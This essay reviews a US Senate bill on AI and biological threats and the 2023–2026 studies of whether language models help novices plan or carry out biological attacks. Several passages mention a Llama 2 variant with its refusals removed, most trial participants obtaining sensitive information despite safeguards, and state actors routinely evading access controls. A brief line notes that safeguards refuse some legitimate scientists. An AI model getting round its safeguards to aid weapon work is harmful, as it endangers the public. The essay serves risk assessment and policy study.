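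During questions, Markey named both bills he had introduced with Budd. Inglesby answered that an assessment should identify for Congress any new legal powers the government needed. John Hickenlooper asked about his own bill with Budd on DNA synthesis. Inglesby praised it but still wanted Congress to bind every buyer. He said the industry favoured regulation because companies that screened their orders spent money that less careful competitors did not.

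Roger Marshall worried that too many guardrails would let America's enemies develop things the United States could not counter. Inglesby replied that the United States could argue for similar standards abroad once it had established its own, and that no government would want its scientists creating pandemic viruses without its knowledge. His answer addresses accidents and careless research better than it addresses Marshall's concern, which was a state that wants a weapon.

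### The case against the warnings

The most detailed criticism came from 1a3orn and concerned open models. In July Amodei had told senators that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but that the path towards much larger ones was very dangerous. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it can do none of this once other people have their own copies. In the autumn the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued in a policy paper that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science*, posted at the start of November, 1a3orn traced every citation about biological risk they could find in that paper.

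1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere and the lack of it is a large part of what stops them. If knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty of building a weapon, a model that supplied all of it would barely change the risk. 1a3orn found that none of the cited work showed that a model met both conditions. Sandbrink's paper was openly speculative. The MIT exercise had no comparison group, yet policy papers repeatedly cited it. The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI were "more than zero evidence", but outsiders could not see the evidence behind them.

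A newer experiment, from largely the same team as the MIT exercise, had a similar weakness. Participants with college or graduate training in biology questioned the standard version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, and a version that the researchers had altered to remove its refusals and trained further on virology. Participants found several, but not all, of the pieces of information that the researchers had judged necessary for obtaining a dangerous virus. The researchers had compiled the list of those pieces from public sources, and no group worked with a search engine alone, so the result could not show how much the model had added.

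The researchers tried to answer this objection in the paper. They argued that models make it quicker to understand a complex subject and to judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They did not claim that models provide information people could never get otherwise. 1a3orn replied that the same reasoning would have justified banning Google. The comparison shows that the argument is incomplete but does not refute it, because a tool that answers follow-up questions may help a beginner much more than a list of web pages. An experiment could measure that difference, but this one had not.

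1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, had funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sandbrink and the organisation where two of the MIT paper's authors worked. 1a3orn considered that the foundation might have sincerely wanted answers and happened to get badly designed studies, or might have wanted material to support a policy it already favoured. The funding is a reason to read the papers carefully, but it cannot settle whether they are right. Their lack of comparison groups is a much stronger objection, and it applies regardless of who funded them.

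Some commenters on the post accepted that current models seemed of little use to terrorists and that the studies lacked proper controls, but disputed 1a3orn's conclusions. 1a3orn had presented the policy paper as a call for a ban. In fact, the paper did not claim that existing models were too risky, and asked developers to assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn had also compared the possible harm to the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people, whereas the main fear was a pandemic that might kill millions. Another commenter responded to 1a3orn's hopes for open AI by arguing that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably be good enough to help with a biological weapon. A defender of open models partly agreed, but noted that electric light and paper also help weapon-makers, and wanted evidence that AI helps them more than it helps everyone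 else.

1a3orn did not discuss Budd's or Markey's bills, and most of the criticism does not apply to them. Weak evidence is a poor basis for restricting open models but a good reason to commission better evidence, which was the purpose of the risk assessment bill. The criticism does expose a flaw in that bill's wording. The bill directed ASPR to assess whether AI "can be used" to develop dangerous agents, and an official could truthfully answer yes about almost any tool useful in biology. The bill did not require ASPR to compare AI with a search engine or a textbook.

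## Tests of whether language models help, and the bill's return in 2025

RAND, the research organisation that Matheny led, ran the comparison that Sandbrink and 1a3orn had found missing. It gave some teams a language model and left others with only the internet. According to a RAND summary reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, its researchers wrote in an interim report of 16 October 2023 that models could generate concerning text, but left the question of practical effect to later research. RAND announced the final results on 25 January 2024.

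### RAND's planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe how twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team used the internet alone and two others also had a language model. RAND used two models from summer 2023, which it identified only as A and B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for at most 80 hours.

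Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) and discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

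| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that RAND labelled satisfactory.

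Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. Scores for teams with the same resources differed by much more than 0.22 points, and those for teams with model A ranged from 2.37 to 5.11. A standard calculation from the scores in the table gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The exercise is good evidence against a large benefit from these two models, but its results are also consistent with a gain of half a point.

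RAND also gave a model to three extra teams in the third scenario. Two had little experience of biology or of language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. No team of beginners worked without a model, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether the model helped. The third extra team was skilled at getting models to answer and earned the highest score, 5.24. However, fewer experts scored its plan, and it skipped the discussion stage, which had tended to lower scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to its careful reading of published research.

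Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. RAND was therefore testing models with their safeguards on, while Amodei's forecast was about models without them. RAND also tested only planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder. According to DailyAI, Mouton said that future models might close the knowledge gap that these could not.

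### OpenAI's trial and Walsh's criticism

OpenAI published a larger trial six days later. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked individually to find the information needed for a single scenario, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

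That standard was controversial. A study that makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by chance, so OpenAI applied a correction that made statistical significance harder to reach. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) reported that the results would have been significant without it. He also criticised the scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps they got right.

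Walsh thought both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group, but had tested only whether they improved written plans. OpenAI said its result was about creating biological threats, but its participants had only looked for information. He also noted that whether a study finds a significant difference depends heavily on how many participants it has. This objection applies more strongly to RAND's study, which had twelve teams, than to OpenAI's.

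The trials left both sceptics and worried researchers wanting better tests of the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, judged that current models posed no immediate risk, but that the research was immature and needed more rigorous methods. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, including Inglesby, urged governments to decide faster which risks mattered most and how to test for them.

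### Budd reintroduces the strategy bill

Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill on 10 February 2025 as S. 501. The Senate text keeps the 180-day deadline and the two required risks of the 2023 version. It still does not mention chemical weapons, although the senators' announcement does.

In its announcement the next day, the Office of Senator Ted Budd cited the same two studies as in 2023, with the same mistakes. It mentioned neither RAND's trial nor OpenAI's, though both were more than a year old.

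The only new evidence was a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese AI app DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". Like the MIT classroom exercise, this is evidence about whether chatbots refuse such requests, but it doesn't show how much their answers would help someone carry out an attack.

Leaving out the trials weakened the case for the bill. RAND had found no measurable benefit from models that were already eighteen months old, but had warned that it did not know how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare, and a stronger one than a press report about a single app.

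### Knowledge tests in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on models' knowledge changed within months. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about solving laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports the same result as OpenAI's o3 model outperforming 94% of the experts.

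A model's high score does not show that a beginner could get equally good answers from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave eight sets of computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

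Even the bottom of that range is a large effect. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

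### Do better answers help in the laboratory?

On 31 December 2025, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which was much more pessimistic than RAND's 2024 report. Brent and McKelvey, who had first posted the paper that June, concluded that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated people in developing biological weapons. They argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because models can put into words much of what a technical project requires.

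Brent and McKelvey's conclusion does not directly contradict RAND's earlier result. Mouton and colleagues had compared the plans of teams with and without older models, while Brent and McKelvey judged whether newer models gave accurate guidance in conversation. Accurate guidance is necessary for a model to help, but only laboratory work can show whether a beginner can follow it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were pilots with ten or fewer people or covered only short tasks. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without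 human guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological requests.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to be significant. Too few people finished for the trial to detect a modest effect on completion, so the researchers looked for smaller signs of progress. Participants with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 monitored stages.

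Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

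The large gain on computer-based tasks was therefore followed by only a small and uncertain one in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues noted that the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most analysis, so participants' poor manual skills did not fully explain the result. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to determine how much those errors mattered.

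*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined that task for the 77 people with models. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing suitable materials. The new one found that only 29 had used materials and an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so success at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. But the 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

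Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it does not measure that effect. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) went further and argued that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills. Their judgement is informed by about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but many beginners in the 2025 trial failed at foundational tasks.

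### Stronger safeguards from 2025 onwards

AI developers took precautions without waiting for laboratory results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials had found a notable gain in novices' ability to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the decision. Anthropic applied the safeguards without having established that the model definitely required them, and OpenAI was similarly cautious with ChatGPT agent two months later.

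Other companies followed with their own measures. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind set formal thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons. A refusal rate is useful for comparing safeguards, but it does not measure how much the model's answers to the other requests would help anyone.

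These decisions show that the companies took the risk seriously enough to accept drawbacks, including refusing some legitimate scientists. They are weaker evidence of the risk itself, since a company may sensibly add safeguards against a danger it cannot rule out.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases since the previous December in which people might have used its models to support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were conducting significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses and were routinely evading its access controls, but not as a sign of imminent attacks. Such researchers already have training and laboratories,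 so the cases are little evidence about the untrained attackers Amodei had described to the Senate.

### How Amodei's forecast fared

Amodei had expected models to be able to supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack between July 2025 and July 2026 if nobody added suitable safeguards. His timing was good on knowledge. By 2025, models were outscoring most virologists on difficult practical questions, and novices with models did far better on computer-based problems than novices without them. These tests do not establish that models could supply every missing piece, but the abilities they show are much closer to his forecast than those he had reported in 2023.

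Planning exercises are harder to interpret because their designs differ so much. RAND found no benefit in 2023, while Anthropic found one in 2025, with newer models and a different task. Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning trial that compared the company's model with Kimi K3, an existing one. That comparison can show whether releasing another model would add to the danger, but not how much either model helps beyond what is already on the internet.

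The laboratory evidence covers only the beginning of the period. Active Site's participants finished on 22 August 2025, four weeks into the period, and used models already available that summer. Their results are evidence against a sudden increase in capable attackers at Amodei's earliest date, but they cannot show how much the models of mid-2026 could help a beginner. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but describes the trials as at an early stage.

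Expert opinion has moved towards Amodei's view. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which 70% believed that AI either already makes it meaningfully more likely that someone will develop a biological weapon or will have this effect within two to three years. That figure includes both people who think AI already does this and people whose forecast is much the same as Amodei's in 2023. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses how far existing tests are from an estimate of real-world risk, which also requires knowing who would attempt an attack and what else would stop them.

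### What the federal government did instead

Congress has not acted on S. 501. In June 2026, the U.S. Senate entry for the bill listed no action after its referral to the HELP Committee on the day Budd introduced it, and in September the official Senate record still contained only the introduced version. Markey was the only cosponsor listed in January 2026. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

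The National Academies produced a study of AI and biosecurity under Executive Order 14110, which had told the Pentagon to commission one, rather than under section 407. They published it in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The study concentrated on biological design tools and found that they could design fairly simple structures such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. The Academies recommended continued monitoring as the tools and their training data improved.

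That advice soon proved useful. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers have since used AI models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a known virus, and no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested. The Academies' report served part of section 407's purpose, and probably sooner than the section would have. But the section would also have covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and required HHS to report on its response.

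The federal work on language models that comes closest to Budd's bill is testing. Bettelheim and Owens report that AI companies consult federal officials about risks voluntarily, and that calls are growing for the government to review models and set safety standards instead. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take on that role. Such reviews might keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, but they would not cover the tasks Budd's bill gave HHS, which were to find gaps in the vaccine supply and decide who coordinates the response to an outbreak.

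A broader health bill could still carry a provision of this kind. Many parts of the main law on health emergencies expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several only temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) announced a new preparedness bill from two House members on 24 November 2026. The sponsors had less than six weeks to pass it before that Congress ended.
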